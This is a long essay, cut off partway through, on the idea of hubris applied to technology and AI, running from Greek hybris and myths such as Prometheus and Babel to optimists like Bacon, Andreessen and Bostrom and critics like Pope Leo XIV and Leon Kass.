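# Technological Ambition as Hubris: Optimists, Critics and the Assessment of AI Risk

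## What the charge of hubris means

Hubris, in modern English, is overconfidence or overreaching that invites disaster. The word is Greek, and for more than two hundred years writers have applied the idea to people who build powerful machines. Defenders of technology reply that the accusation is a harmful superstition, since inventions save lives. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the quarrel, because the leading AI companies openly intend to build systems that can do anything a human can do. Whether the idea of hubris helps or hinders a sober judgement of the risks depends first on what the accusers mean by it.

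A single charge of hubris can contain different complaints. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on AI, in which he asked everyone to stop building "yet another Tower of Babel". The computer scientist Cal Newport took up the image the following week in *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*. He called it hubris for some AI leaders to talk of a guaranteed income for people whose work their models will have taken over, or of a happy life beside benevolent machines. He was partly complaining that the executives promise too much, and he noted with approval that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just admitted to being wrong about how many jobs AI would automate. But Newport also objected that the industry has taken on the role of priest and prophet, and told it to leave religion to the Pope. If the executives are only boasting, they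 are not building the kind of tower the Pope warned about.

The economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2024) used the word in another sense in *A Tale of Frankenstein*. He reads Mary Shelley's novel as a warning against hubris because the creature turns on its creator, and in that case the experiment has succeeded too well.

### The Greek word

In classical Athens *hybris* was an offence for which a citizen could bring a public prosecution. (Scholars now often write *hybris* for the ancient concept and *hubris* for the modern one.) In a large study of 1992, the classicist Nick Fisher argued that hybris is essentially an act, a deliberate insult that shames or dishonours somebody. He rejected the long-held reading of the word as pride that the gods punish. Fisher relies mainly on Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, where hybris means doing or saying things that bring shame on a victim, for no gain beyond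 the pleasure of feeling superior. A man in court could therefore admit that he had struck his neighbour but deny hybris, if he had struck for some other reason. On this account an inventor working alone does not commit hybris, however grand the plans, because there is nobody to insult.

In *Hybris, Dishonour, and Thinking Big*, Douglas Cairns (1996) accepted much of this but argued that Fisher had given the act priority over the attitude. Aristotle says that hybris involves *prohairesis*, which Fisher translates as "intention", but in Aristotle's ethics the term means a deliberate choice that flows from a settled character. A person can steal on purpose without being a thief by character, and can likewise mean to insult someone in a moment of anger without having the disposition that hybris requires.

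Cairns also found cases with no particular victim. In Euripides' *Trojan Women*, Helen enjoys having foreigners prostrate themselves before her. Cairns counts her conduct as hybris even though she intends no insult, because her inflated idea of her own worth slights the honour of all those who do not share it.

The Persian king Xerxes is the ancient case closest to engineering. He bridged the strait between Asia and Europe, had the sea whipped, and marched on Greece. In Aeschylus' *Persians*, the ghost of his father, Darius, blames the army's looting of temples, which fits Fisher's definition of hybris well. Darius also blames thoughts too big for a mortal, which fits less well, because Fisher maintains that "thinking big" and hybris are not the same thing. Cairns (2024), in *Húbris, antiga e moderna*, points to Herodotus' version, where the king's uncle Artabanus says that the plan will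 make Persian hybris grow. Most of what Artabanus tells the king is advice about risk that is sensible even to someone who doesn't believe in the Greek gods. He warns that great armies have often fallen to small ones and that confidence does not always lead to success.

The dispute has since narrowed. In 2025 Cairns, the psychiatrist Nick Bouras and the management scholar Eugene Sadler-Smith published a Cambridge volume that brings classicists together with psychologists and students of business. The *Introduction* (Cairns, Bouras and colleagues, 2025) notes that these disciplines had rarely talked to each other. According to a review of *Hubris, ancient and modern* in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* (2026), classicists now generally agree that hybris belongs to Greek thinking about honour, but still disagree about how to weigh a person's disposition against the effects of the act. Fisher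 concedes in the volume that he may have paid too little attention to disposition. The reviewer doubts that the remaining disagreement is large, since someone with a hybristic character will presumably harm somebody eventually.

Another chapter, by Mirko Canevaro, is more directly relevant to disputes about technology. Greek elites accused their social inferiors of hybris for wanting more than their station allowed. The same accusation could be used to restrain a bully or to keep a poor man in his place.

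### The modern word

The English word "hubris" has largely lost the ancient sense of dishonouring a victim. The University of Surrey's *Hubris project*, which studies business leaders, defines hubris as excessive self-confidence, exaggerated self-belief, overweening pride and contempt for advice and criticism. In 2007 David Owen, a physician and former British foreign secretary, described a "hubris syndrome", a change of personality that some leaders undergo while they hold power. He and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson later listed fourteen symptoms, including a loss of contact with reality and a habit of neglecting the details of policy out of self-assurance. The modern concept also has a favourable side, which the ancient one never had. Psychologists in the Cambridge volume report that people who think better of themselves than the facts warrant suffer less from depression and pursue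 their goals more successfully.

Cairns's 2024 article lists what the two concepts share: an inflated view of one's own importance and powers, blindness to the role of luck, and a tendency to underrate risk. Some of this can be checked. The article cites a survey of 2,000 start-up founders, in which 81% put their chances of success at seven in ten or better and a third put them at ten in ten. Fewer than half of new companies in Britain and the United States survive more than five years.

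Cairns has found no clear case in ancient Greek of a person sincerely saying "I am acting with hybris", and suspects that the same holds for modern hubris. The word expresses an observer's judgement or a victim's complaint about someone else. For this reason Cairns doubts whether management scholars will ever find an objective point at which healthy confidence turns into hubris. The same doubt applies to AI, because a critic who calls a laboratory hubristic is describing how its conduct looks from outside, which does not show what its machines will do.

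### Four accusations under one name

Critics who accuse technologists of hubris usually have one or more of four things in mind.

The *charge of incapacity* is that the makers cannot do what they promise, as when a company advertises a robot doctor that cannot distinguish a cough from a sneeze. The *charge of trespass* is that they must not do it, because it crosses a moral or sacred limit. A believer might object to a thinking machine that works perfectly, on the grounds that only God should make minds. The *charge of lost control* is that the makers cannot foresee, govern or answer for what they make, as when a warehouse robot told to clear the floor also removes the night watchman, and nobody can find the off switch. The *charge of domination* is that power over nature is in fact the power of some people over others. For example, a landlord's cameras may work exactly as intended and leave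 the tenants unable to meet in private.

All four appear in current writing about AI. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, dismisses "artificial general intelligence", the industry's declared goal, as an arbitrary collection of abilities that makes no scientific sense as an account of human intelligence. Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) links the Pope's warning to the serpent's promise in Eden that human beings would be like gods. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), objects to technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to keep humanity safe from it.

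None of these accusations follows from another, and different evidence bears on each. A working machine refutes the charge of incapacity but does not affect the other three. Proof that the makers can control the machine would answer the charge of lost control, but it might make the charge of domination more pressing, since a machine they fully control is a better tool for ruling others than one they don't. No engineering result could settle the charge of trespass.

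The charge of incapacity also conflicts with the other charges. If nobody can build the machine, it cannot escape human control, and no owner can use it to rule others. A critic cannot consistently claim both that superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human experts in nearly every field) is a fantasy and that it will kill everyone.

A critic can combine the charges by specifying which machine they mean. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* is sceptical of superintelligence but warns that an unreliable system can do major harm if people give it access and authority and then fail to watch it. This is still a charge of lost control, but over a less capable machine than the one advertised. Ball similarly combines incapacity with domination. In his view, a society infatuated with AI hands great power to the industry, and this can happen even where the machines fall short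 of the promises. The charge of trespass may apply to the attempt alone, as it did for the builders of Babel, who never finished their tower.

### Prometheus, Icarus and the golem

Later writers took much of their imagery from a few old stories, which are less uniform than their modern use suggests.

The Greek poet Hesiod, writing around 700 BC, tells the story of Prometheus as one of crime and punishment. Prometheus, a Titan, cheats Zeus over the division of a sacrifice. Zeus withholds fire from humanity, and Prometheus steals it back in a hollow fennel stalk. Zeus has him chained and sends an eagle to eat his liver, which grows back every night. The gods also punish humanity, which was better off before Prometheus began to help. They make Pandora, the first woman, who opens a jar and lets out toil and disease, leaving only hope inside.

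*Prometheus Bound*, a play of the fifth century BC traditionally attributed to Aeschylus, reverses this. Zeus is a new and brutal tyrant who had planned to wipe out the human race, and Prometheus suffers for having prevented it. Besides fire, Prometheus has given people numbers, writing, medicine, ships and metalworking. He has also given them blind hopes, so that they no longer foresee their own deaths. Zeus's henchman taunts the chained Prometheus with the word *hybris* at the start of the play, and Prometheus later uses it against Hermes, the messenger of Zeus.

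The story of Prometheus thus served both sides long before anyone applied it to machines. Whether readers see him as a thief or a liberator depends on whether they think the limit he broke was just or tyrannical. The same division later appeared in the Shelleys' works. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in January 1818, and that autumn her husband Percy began *Prometheus Unbound*, whose hero Skidelsky describes as the ideal revolutionary.

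The myth of Daedalus and Icarus is an odder warning than its reputation suggests, because the invention works. Daedalus, a craftsman held on Crete by King Minos, builds wings of feathers and wax for himself and his son. In the Roman poet Ovid's telling, he warns Icarus that the spray will weigh down the feathers if he flies too low and the sun will melt the wax if he flies too high. Icarus climbs and drowns, while Daedalus keeps to the middle course and lands safely. His survival makes the story hard to use as a condemnation of flight itself. In *AI: a very human tragedy*, the literary critic Terry Eagleton (2026) writes of a species undone by its own achievements. The magazine UnHerd put a picture of the pair at the head of the essay, although Eagleton attributes the disaster to organised greed.

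The golem comes from Jewish tradition. In the Talmud a Babylonian rabbi, Rava, creates a man and sends him to a colleague, who speaks to him, gets no reply and tells him to return to dust. The golem becomes dangerous only in much later legends from Poland and Prague, in which a rabbi makes a servant out of clay and brings it to life with a holy word. The servant grows too large, or runs wild when its master forgets to disable it before the Sabbath. In one Polish version the rabbi rubs out the first letter of *emet* (truth) on the golem's forehead, which leaves *met* (dead). This stops the golem, but its clay falls on the rabbi and crushes him.

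### Technological optimism and sober assessment

*Technological optimism* is the view that expanding human power through technology is good on the whole and that its harms can be managed. An optimist can still believe that some inventions are bad, that every invention does some harm, or that a particular company is selling nonsense. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* is optimistic in this sense. It calls for government standards and independent testing of powerful AI, but rejects a ban on superintelligence because such systems might provide vaccines or a defence against an asteroid.

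Judging between such an optimist and a critic requires four things. The first is a mechanism, meaning the steps by which the machine would lead to the harm. The second is the likelihood of the harm, with some reason for the figure. The third is its severity, which covers how many people would suffer and whether they could recover. The fourth is the downside of the alternatives, since holding back also harms people if it delays a cure, and may achieve little if somebody else builds the machine anyway.

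The last three can be combined in a simple calculation. Let *p* be the probability of the harm if the work goes ahead, *q* the probability if the makers hold back, *H* the size of the harm, and *B* the benefit that holding back would give up. If we compare only expected gains and losses, restraint is worthwhile when (*p* − *q*) × *H* is greater than *B*. Optimists and critics can dispute any of these terms, and two people who agree on *p* may still disagree about *B*.

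Public arguments about AI seldom supply the whole list. Prospect reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. That gives a likelihood and a severity, but no mechanism or alternative. Persuasion suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and noticing how much more plausible the sentence becomes. The new sentence may be more plausible, but the test compares only likelihoods. A drug that cures nine patients in ten and kills the tenth succeeds far more often than it fails, yet no regulator would approve it for headaches, though it would be a major advance against a disease that kills everyone who catches it.

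Evidence of hubris in the modern sense is of limited use in such an assessment. If the makers resemble the start-up founders in the survey, outsiders should discount the makers' own figure for *p*, though the survey does not show by how much. The charge of trespass does not enter the formula, because a person who believes that nobody may build a mind will believe it even when *p* is zero.

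## The optimists' case for technological ambition

Technological optimists usually rest their case on *B*, the benefit lost by holding back. They argue that if this benefit is large enough, ambition is a duty and timidity a vice. The argument is about four hundred years old, and several of its best advocates drew on the same myths as their opponents.

### The duty to relieve suffering

The English statesman and philosopher Francis Bacon was an early and influential advocate. In *The New Atlantis*, a fable that his executor published in 1627, the year after his death, Bacon imagined an island with a great research institute called Salomon's House. According to the preface, he meant it as the model for a college producing "great and marvellous works for the benefit of man". One of the institute's fathers tells a visitor that its founders sought the knowledge of causes and "the effecting of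 all things possible". A list of hoped-for works at the end of the fable starts with longer life and includes cures for diseases thought incurable, as well as new instruments of war and poison.

Bacon reasoned as a Christian that charity obliges people to relieve suffering, that much suffering has natural causes, and that whoever understands a cause can often remove it. Research is therefore a work of charity, and a society that neglects it leaves people in pain whom it could have helped. In the *Novum Organum* (1620), Bacon wrote that knowledge and human power are synonymous, because ignorance of the cause frustrates the effect. He also wrote that people subdue nature only by submitting to it, so he did not think such power defies nature. A builder, for example, has to design a bridge around the strength of the stone.

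Bacon had already reinterpreted the old stories in *The Wisdom of the Ancients* (1609). In the version of the Prometheus myth that he follows, human beings respond to the gift of fire by complaining about it to Jupiter, who is so pleased that he gives them perpetual youth. Bacon approves of the complaint, since people who think their arts are already perfect stop looking for better ones. The only trespass he condemns is Prometheus's attempt to violate Minerva, the goddess of wisdom, which he takes to mean the attempt to bring divine matters under human reason. He is defending a boundary between science and theology, which curing the sick does not cross.

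Daedalus is a harder case. In *Dædalus*, Bacon calls him a man of the greatest genius and very bad character. Daedalus made the device that led to the birth of the Minotaur, then the labyrinth that hid it, then the thread that led people out. Bacon concludes that the mechanical arts "serve as well for the cure as for the hurt" and can mostly undo the harm they cause. He admits that guns and poisons have outdone the Minotaur in cruelty. He also doubts that laws can suppress forbidden arts, since people everywhere practice them in secret, and thinks such arts more often die out because they don't work as promised. That may be true of fortune-telling, but guns do work, so his argument gives no reason to expect them to die out.

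Bacon's optimism came with precautions. The fellows of Salomon's House discuss which inventions to publish, swear an oath to conceal the rest, and keep some of those even from the state.

### Whether knowledge improves people

Bacon portrays Daedalus as a man whose skill as a craftsman did not improve his character. Two writers of the 1790s, however, argued that knowledge would improve character as well as tools in the long run.

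The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* while hiding from the revolutionary government, and died in custody in 1794. He divided history into nine past stages and a tenth still to come. He expected that in the tenth, inequality between nations would disappear, inequality within them would shrink, and human beings themselves would improve. He expected education to cause most of these changes. He thought that people who understood their rights and could calculate their interests would not have to trust a priest or a master, and that much vice came from mistaken ideas of one's own interest. He also expected medicine to lengthen life with no limit that anyone could name. He answered the objection that population might then outrun food by saying that people would by that time recognise a duty to give their children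 happiness as well as existence.

William Godwin, the English political philosopher and father of Mary Shelley, published his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* in 1793. In a later edition he set out the argument in five steps:

1. Sound reasoning and truth, if someone communicates them adequately, always defeat error.
2. People can communicate them adequately.
3. Truth is therefore omnipotent.
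4. Human vices and moral weakness are therefore not invincible.
5. Human beings are therefore perfectible, by which Godwin meant capable of continual improvement. He did not expect them ever to become perfect.

If Godwin is right, nobody needs to worry much that human power will outrun human wisdom, because the growth of knowledge increases both. But he treats wrongdoing as a kind of error, and only some of it is. The spread of knowledge presumably helped to end the burning of witches, but studying chemistry may only make a poisoner more skilled at poisoning.

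### Carlyle and Walker on machinery

By the 1820s steam engines had made the question less abstract. In *Signs of the Times* (1829), Thomas Carlyle calls his period the "Mechanical Age" and welcomes the thought that people now are, or might be, much better fed, clothed and housed, though later readers have often mistaken the essay for an attack on machines. He begins by mocking prophets of doom, who had wrongly predicted Britain's ruin for fifty years. He notes that machinery is driving craftsmen from their workshops and widening the distance between rich and poor, but he leaves that problem to the economists.

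Carlyle himself complained that people had fallen into the habit of treating education, religion and politics as machinery too, as though the right apparatus would produce wisdom or virtue without any effort from the people inside it. A school system, for example, could now process children in bulk with whatever teachers were available. He distinguished "Mechanics", which deals with outward arrangements and motives such as reward and punishment, from "Dynamics", which deals with the inner sources of love, wonder, poetry and religion. He thought a society needs both. Too much attention to the inner side produces superstition and fanaticism, while too much to the outer side slowly destroys the moral force on which everything else depends. He uses the old image of overreaching, comparing his contemporaries to Titans who pile mountain on mountain to conquer heaven. Yet he ends hopefully, expecting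 Mechanism to become a willing servant one day.

Timothy Walker, an American lawyer, replied in the *North American Review* in 1831 with a *Defence of Mechanical Philosophy*, which *Perfect Slaves* (Cardoso, 2008) quotes at length. Walker argued that people must meet their bodily needs before they do anything else, so the more of that work "inert matter" does, the more time they have for the mind. If machines met every bodily need, nothing would prevent all of mankind from becoming philosophers, poets and lovers of art. He conceded that large numbers of people might suddenly lose their jobs with no training for anything else, but called this a temporary inconvenience.

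Walker's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks drudgery is ennobling, but it doesn't quite answer Carlyle, who was asking what people would be like once they had leisure. Cardoso observes that Walker dismisses Carlyle's concern with the inner life as mysticism while promising much the same goods himself. Walker also assumes that the free time will go to the person whose work the machine does. If a loom halves the labour in a piece of cloth, each weaver may go home at noon, or the owner may dismiss half the weavers. The loom's design doesn't determine which happens.

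### Haldane and Russell

The First World War made it much harder to regard machinery as a source of leisure. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had fought in the war, gave a talk called *Daedalus, or Science and the Future* to a Cambridge society in February 1923. He opened with a memory of a battlefield where the shellfire seemed to matter more than the men. He asked whether science had let loose a monster that would destroy its makers, but he went on to defend science.

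Haldane's best-known argument is against the charge of trespass. He said that every great invention "from fire to flying" had struck somebody as an insult to a god, and that biological inventions also strike people as perversions. His example was milk. Drinking the fluid with which a cow feeds her calf, and letting some of it rot into cheese, ought to be disgusting, but people who grew up with the practice never notice. He also imagined an undergraduate essay written 150 years in the future, when most babies grow outside the womb and nobody minds. If new things feel sacrilegious only until people get used to them, the feeling is poor evidence of a moral limit. The argument is strong but limited. It does not show that everything that looks like blasphemy is good, and it has no bearing on whether a new machine is safe.

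The philosopher Bertrand Russell answered Haldane in *Icarus, or the Future of Science* (1924). He wrote that his long experience of statesmen and governments made him fear that science would serve the power of dominant groups instead of human happiness. He did not disagree with Haldane about sacrilege. He argued that science had given communities more power to indulge their collective passions without making people kinder or more self-controlled, and he believed the strongest of these passions were hatred of other groups and rivalry with them. If physiologists learned to inject people with kindliness, officials would use the discovery for that purpose only if they were already kindly. Otherwise, they would more likely inject soldiers with ferocity. Russell's main hope was that one power, perhaps the United States, would come to dominate the world and gradually form an orderly world government,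 though he was not sure that this would be better than collapse.

Haldane and Russell agreed on more than their titles suggest. Both thought science magnifies existing evils, and Haldane never claimed that it makes people good. But Haldane expected applied science to magnify injustices until ordinary people could no longer bear them and ended them. He even found some comfort in the thought that nowhere behind the front would be safe in the next world war, since that would put the keenest nationalists in danger too. Russell expected the people who profit from an injustice to control the new powers as well, and to use them against anyone who objected.

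The Second World War is evidence against the comforting part of Haldane's view. Bombers did carry the war to people far from the front, but the prospect of this did not prevent the war. The collapse of civilisation that Russell feared did not happen either, and several of the countries that fought built lasting peace and fairer societies afterwards. People can learn from disaster as Haldane expected only if those who suffer survive, understand what has happened to them, and keep enough power to act.

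### Fear as a recurring story

Modern optimists also argue that the critics' past warnings have proved wrong. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), describes a genre of dark warnings that a decadent society is about to pay for its technology. He traces it back through the Romantic reaction against factories to Prometheus, Pandora and Faust. He says elsewhere that disaster scenarios are easy to invent and always find an audience. He argues that such warnings keep failing because the people who issue them forget that societies have laws, norms and institutions that adapt.

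Pinker's first example concerns Russell's fear of dominant groups. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told a class that included Pinker not to work on speech recognition, because he thought its only conceivable use was government surveillance. Pinker replies that freedom of thought has varied with institutions and hardly at all with technology. People burned heretics when they still wrote with quills, and Britain jailed Russell himself for his pacifism when the most advanced medium was the wireless. The most technologically advanced countries also tend to be the freest. This shows that technology alone does not produce tyranny, but it leaves open whether technology helps a tyrant who already has power, because the advanced countries in the comparison mostly had free institutions to begin with.

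On AI, Pinker argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal and does not include a desire to dominate, which humans got from natural selection. He also thinks the fear of a badly specified goal refutes itself, because it assumes engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand a request. However, a machine might understand a request and still pursue something else. Pinker also relied on the limits of AI at the time, which he described as unable to reason in steps or abstractly, a description that is now badly out of date.

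His best evidence is that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers studied the accident figures and responded with thousands of regulations, devices and design changes.

We can learn a good deal from this record about dangers of the same kind. Engineers could learn from plane crashes because most of humanity survived them. An error that killed everyone would leave no one to study it, so a surviving species will always find that its past errors were survivable, however lucky it has been. Even without that complication, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a civilisation has made 100 inventions, each of which had an independent 3% chance of destroying it. It would still have had about a 5% chance of surviving them all (0.97^100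 ≈ 0.05). Most real inventions, such as the sewing machine, could not have ended the world, so they don't belong in such a list.

Pinker's partial reply is that engineers can learn about large failures from small ones. For example, they can bend a wing on a test rig until it breaks without endangering anyone. Whether this method works for AI depends on whether the way a weak system misbehaves shows how a powerful one would. Separately, the record of past prophets is more mixed than Pinker allows.

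### Andreessen's manifesto

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, co-founder of a16z, has made the most combative version of the case. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) complains that the myth of Prometheus "haunts our nightmares" in updated forms such as Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and Terminator. Bacon thought that people master nature by submitting to it, but Andreessen wants technology to be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown", a line he adapted from the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti's description of poetry.

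Optimists back their slogans with an economic argument. Growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, so technology is the only permanent source of growth. It has already provided answers to hunger, darkness, cold and infectious disease. Its makers keep only about 2% of the value it creates, according to work by the economist William Nordhaus, and everyone else gets the rest. AI is the most general problem-solver yet, so it should do more good than any earlier technology.

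Andreessen also turns the charge of hubris against credentialed experts and central planners, whom he accuses of "playing God" by making decisions for millions of others without suffering the consequences. He draws on Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist, who argued that no central authority can gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. This is a serious objection to a regulator who claims to know which inventions the world will need in thirty years. But it applies just as well to a company that builds something dangerous to people who never bought it. Those people take no part in the sale, so the company can't learn from prices what they would accept. Nordhaus's 2% also leaves out harm to bystanders, because it measures only how the gains are divided.

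The manifesto lists "risk management" and "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) among the names for what it describes as a campaign against technology and life. Fortune (2023) called the manifesto a political-economic tract and a tirade against institutions and risk management, among other targets. Its opposition to risk management also puts Andreessen at odds with Pinker, because the 95% fall in accidental deaths that Pinker cites came largely from managing risk. Nuclear power is Andreessen's best example for his view. He says reactors went unbuilt because of the Precautionary Principle, the rule that uncertainty about a serious danger is no excuse for failing to guard against it. Coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, so excessive caution about reactors has probably caused many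 deaths.

### The cost of delay

Andreessen concludes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths a blocked AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". Calling them murder goes too far, because by that standard an investor who backs a photo-sharing app instead of a malaria vaccine is also a murderer. The claim that slowing AI will cause deaths deserves a proper calculation.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay means 6 million more deaths, or about 0.07% of the 8.2 billion people now alive. A year's delay therefore saves more present lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, the threshold rises to about 0.7 percentage points.

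In 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, published a more careful version of the optimists' case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only the interests of people who already exist. Since all of them will die anyway unless medicine changes drastically, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Suppose, to use invented figures, that people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,000 if superintelligence went well. Building it then gives them more expected years than never building it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 96%.

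That startling number comes from comparing building the technology now with never building it. With the same figures, waiting only one year deprives about 0.7% of people of their long lives, so the wait is worthwhile if a year of safety research cuts the risk by roughly 0.7 of a percentage point. Bostrom concludes that on many assumptions the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

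The result is very different if future generations count. In 2003 Bostrom calculated that, on a utilitarian view that includes everyone who might ever live, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

The cost-of-delay argument also tends to treat "AI" as a single thing that society either has or lacks. A government could hold back the most powerful general systems while hospitals kept using narrower ones to find drugs, so the delay would do less harm. A stronger argument for the optimists is that delay may achieve nothing. If one country stops and another builds the same system a few months later, *p* and *q* are nearly equal, and patients will have died during the delay for almost no benefit.

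### Optimism with conditions

Optimists need not treat caution as the enemy, as Andreessen does. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has founded two AI companies, answered the manifesto by calling himself a techno-optimist too. He pointed out that Andreessen never mentions Chernobyl or thalidomide, and gives no credit to the airworthiness rules that make flying so safe. He also noticed that Andreessen lists Russell among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Russell, who wrote *Icarus*, would probably not have wanted to be included.

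Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out the conditional view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that powerful AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thought intelligence alone could not achieve this instantly, because experiments take time, cells grow at their own speed, and people have to agree to take part in clinical trials. Amodei said he concentrates on risks because they are the only obstacle to this future. He also disliked hearing heads of AI companies talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, which is close to Newport's complaint about the industry.

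An unconditional optimist treats the benefit, *B* in the earlier formula, as guaranteed, while a conditional optimist notices that human extinction would eliminate it, because no one would be left to use the cures. The better the future Amodei describes, the more people could lose by pursuing it carelessly.

Both kinds of optimism have since had powerful spokesmen. In February 2025 the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that the AI future would be won by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety". That June, Sam Altman of OpenAI published *The Gentle Singularity*, which predicted that the 2030s would bring abundant intelligence and energy. He proposed solving alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated. He did not promise that OpenAI would wait if alignment remained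 unsolved. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, was darker than his earlier essay and doubted that human institutions were mature enough for the power they were about to receive. It nevertheless called stopping or substantially slowing the technology untenable, though by September Amodei was calling for a slowdown.

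## The case that some powers are not ours to take

Optimists weigh lives saved against lives lost, but this does not answer the objection that some powers are not ours to take. Religious critics appeal to God, while secular critics appeal to attitudes, such as humility, that people need to live decently together. The most prominent recent example of the objection does not call for an end to invention, although optimists often think both kinds of critic are demanding one.

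### Babel and Jerusalem

In the story of Babel, which takes up nine verses of Genesis, all people speak one language. They settle on a plain, learn to bake bricks, and decide to build a city with a tower reaching to the heavens, to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered over the earth. God comes down, sees that nothing they plan will now be impossible for them, and confuses their language, and they scatter and stop building.

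Preachers often treat the Babel story as a punishment for pride, but the text does not mention pride or any commandment that the builders broke. Some readers find the offence in the wish for fame, others in the attempt to reach heaven, and others in the refusal to spread out and fill the earth, as God had told Noah's family to do. Anyone who uses Babel as a warning about technology has to choose one of these, since the building technology itself was presumably not the offence.

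Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica humanitas* on 15 May 2026 and published it ten days later. It is 42,000 words long, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, "Magnifica Humanitas"* (2026). In paragraphs 7 to 10, Leo contrasts Babel with Nehemiah's rebuilding of Jerusalem. Nehemiah was a Jewish official at the Persian court who got the king's permission to repair the city's ruined walls. According to the Book of Nehemiah, he inspected the damage by night, then divided the work among priests, goldsmiths, perfume-makers and ordinary families, many of whom repaired the stretch nearest their own houses. When the poor complained that creditors were taking their fields and children, he made the rich give the land back. The builders finished the walls in 52 days.

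A city wall and a tower are both works of engineering, so the contrast between them makes sense only if the fault at Babel lay in why and how people built, which is what Leo condemns. A hospital with too few radiologists might use an AI system to read scans and let its doctors decide how far to trust it. Another might buy the same system so that its director can boast about it, and the director might dismiss anyone who reports an error. Only the second hospital's director resembles the builders of Babel.

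In paragraph 111, Leo describes innovation as a share in God's work of creation, which is close to Bacon's view that research is a work of charity. He also warns against unfounded fears in paragraph 14. The encyclical gives little support to the view that building intelligent machines is always forbidden.

Leo comes closer to drawing a boundary in paragraphs 115 to 120, where he discusses transhumanism, the movement to overcome ageing, death and other human limits through technology, and defends the worth of limits. His defence cannot cover every limit, because smallpox was a limit too and the Catholic Church runs thousands of hospitals. He therefore needs a way to distinguish limits worth keeping from afflictions worth curing. A believer can appeal to what God intended for human beings, but two American thinkers had already looked for an answer that might also persuade people who do not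 believe in God.

### Kass on repugnance

In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. A commission appointed by President Clinton concluded that cloning a human being was morally unacceptable "at this time" and recommended a ban for three to five years. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Leon Kass (1998), a physician and biochemist, wanted much more than a temporary ban. He knew the procedure was unreliable, since the scientists had transferred 277 nuclei to produce one lamb, but he would have objected even if it had worked perfectly. He thought cloning would turn children into things their parents make instead of beget, and that it expressed a wish to control the future while accepting no control over oneself.

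Kass takes people's disgust at cloning as evidence that cloning is wrong. In a passage that Econlib (2009) quotes, he calls repugnance "the emotional expression of deep wisdom", which we cannot fully articulate through reason. He asks whether anyone can give an adequate argument against incest between a father and a consenting adult daughter, or against mutilating a corpse. Most people cannot, but they still believe these acts are wrong. Kass is right that people can know something is wrong before they can explain why.

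However, disgust is an unreliable guide. Many white Americans once felt revulsion at marriages between black and white people, and they were just as confident in it and as unable to explain it. A defender of Kass can answer that only some revulsion is wise, but the defender then needs a separate reason to tell the wise cases from the foolish ones, and the argument rests on that reason rather than on revulsion.

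Haldane had argued that every biological invention seems perverse until people get used to it, so the feeling proves little. Kass agrees that people get used to such inventions but draws the opposite conclusion. He quotes Dostoevsky's murderer Raskolnikov, who says that man gets used to everything, "the beast!", and he complains that films, jokes and test-tube babies had made people readier to accept cloning. Disgust might therefore fade because people have learned something or because they have grown numb, and we can tell which only from the results.

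So far, the evidence from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) favours Haldane over Kass. In 1972 Kass argued that making babies without sex would undermine the support that biological parenthood gives to marriage. More than ten million people have since been born through IVF, and their parents seem to love them as much as other parents love theirs. Marriage has weakened in many rich countries, but Kass himself lists several other causes, including the contraceptive pill and easier divorce.

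### Sandel on giftedness

In *The Case Against Perfection*, an essay in the April 2004 *Atlantic Monthly*, the political philosopher Michael Sandel tried to give the reasons that Kass thought nobody could fully state. The essay is about enhancement, the use of medicine to improve healthy people.

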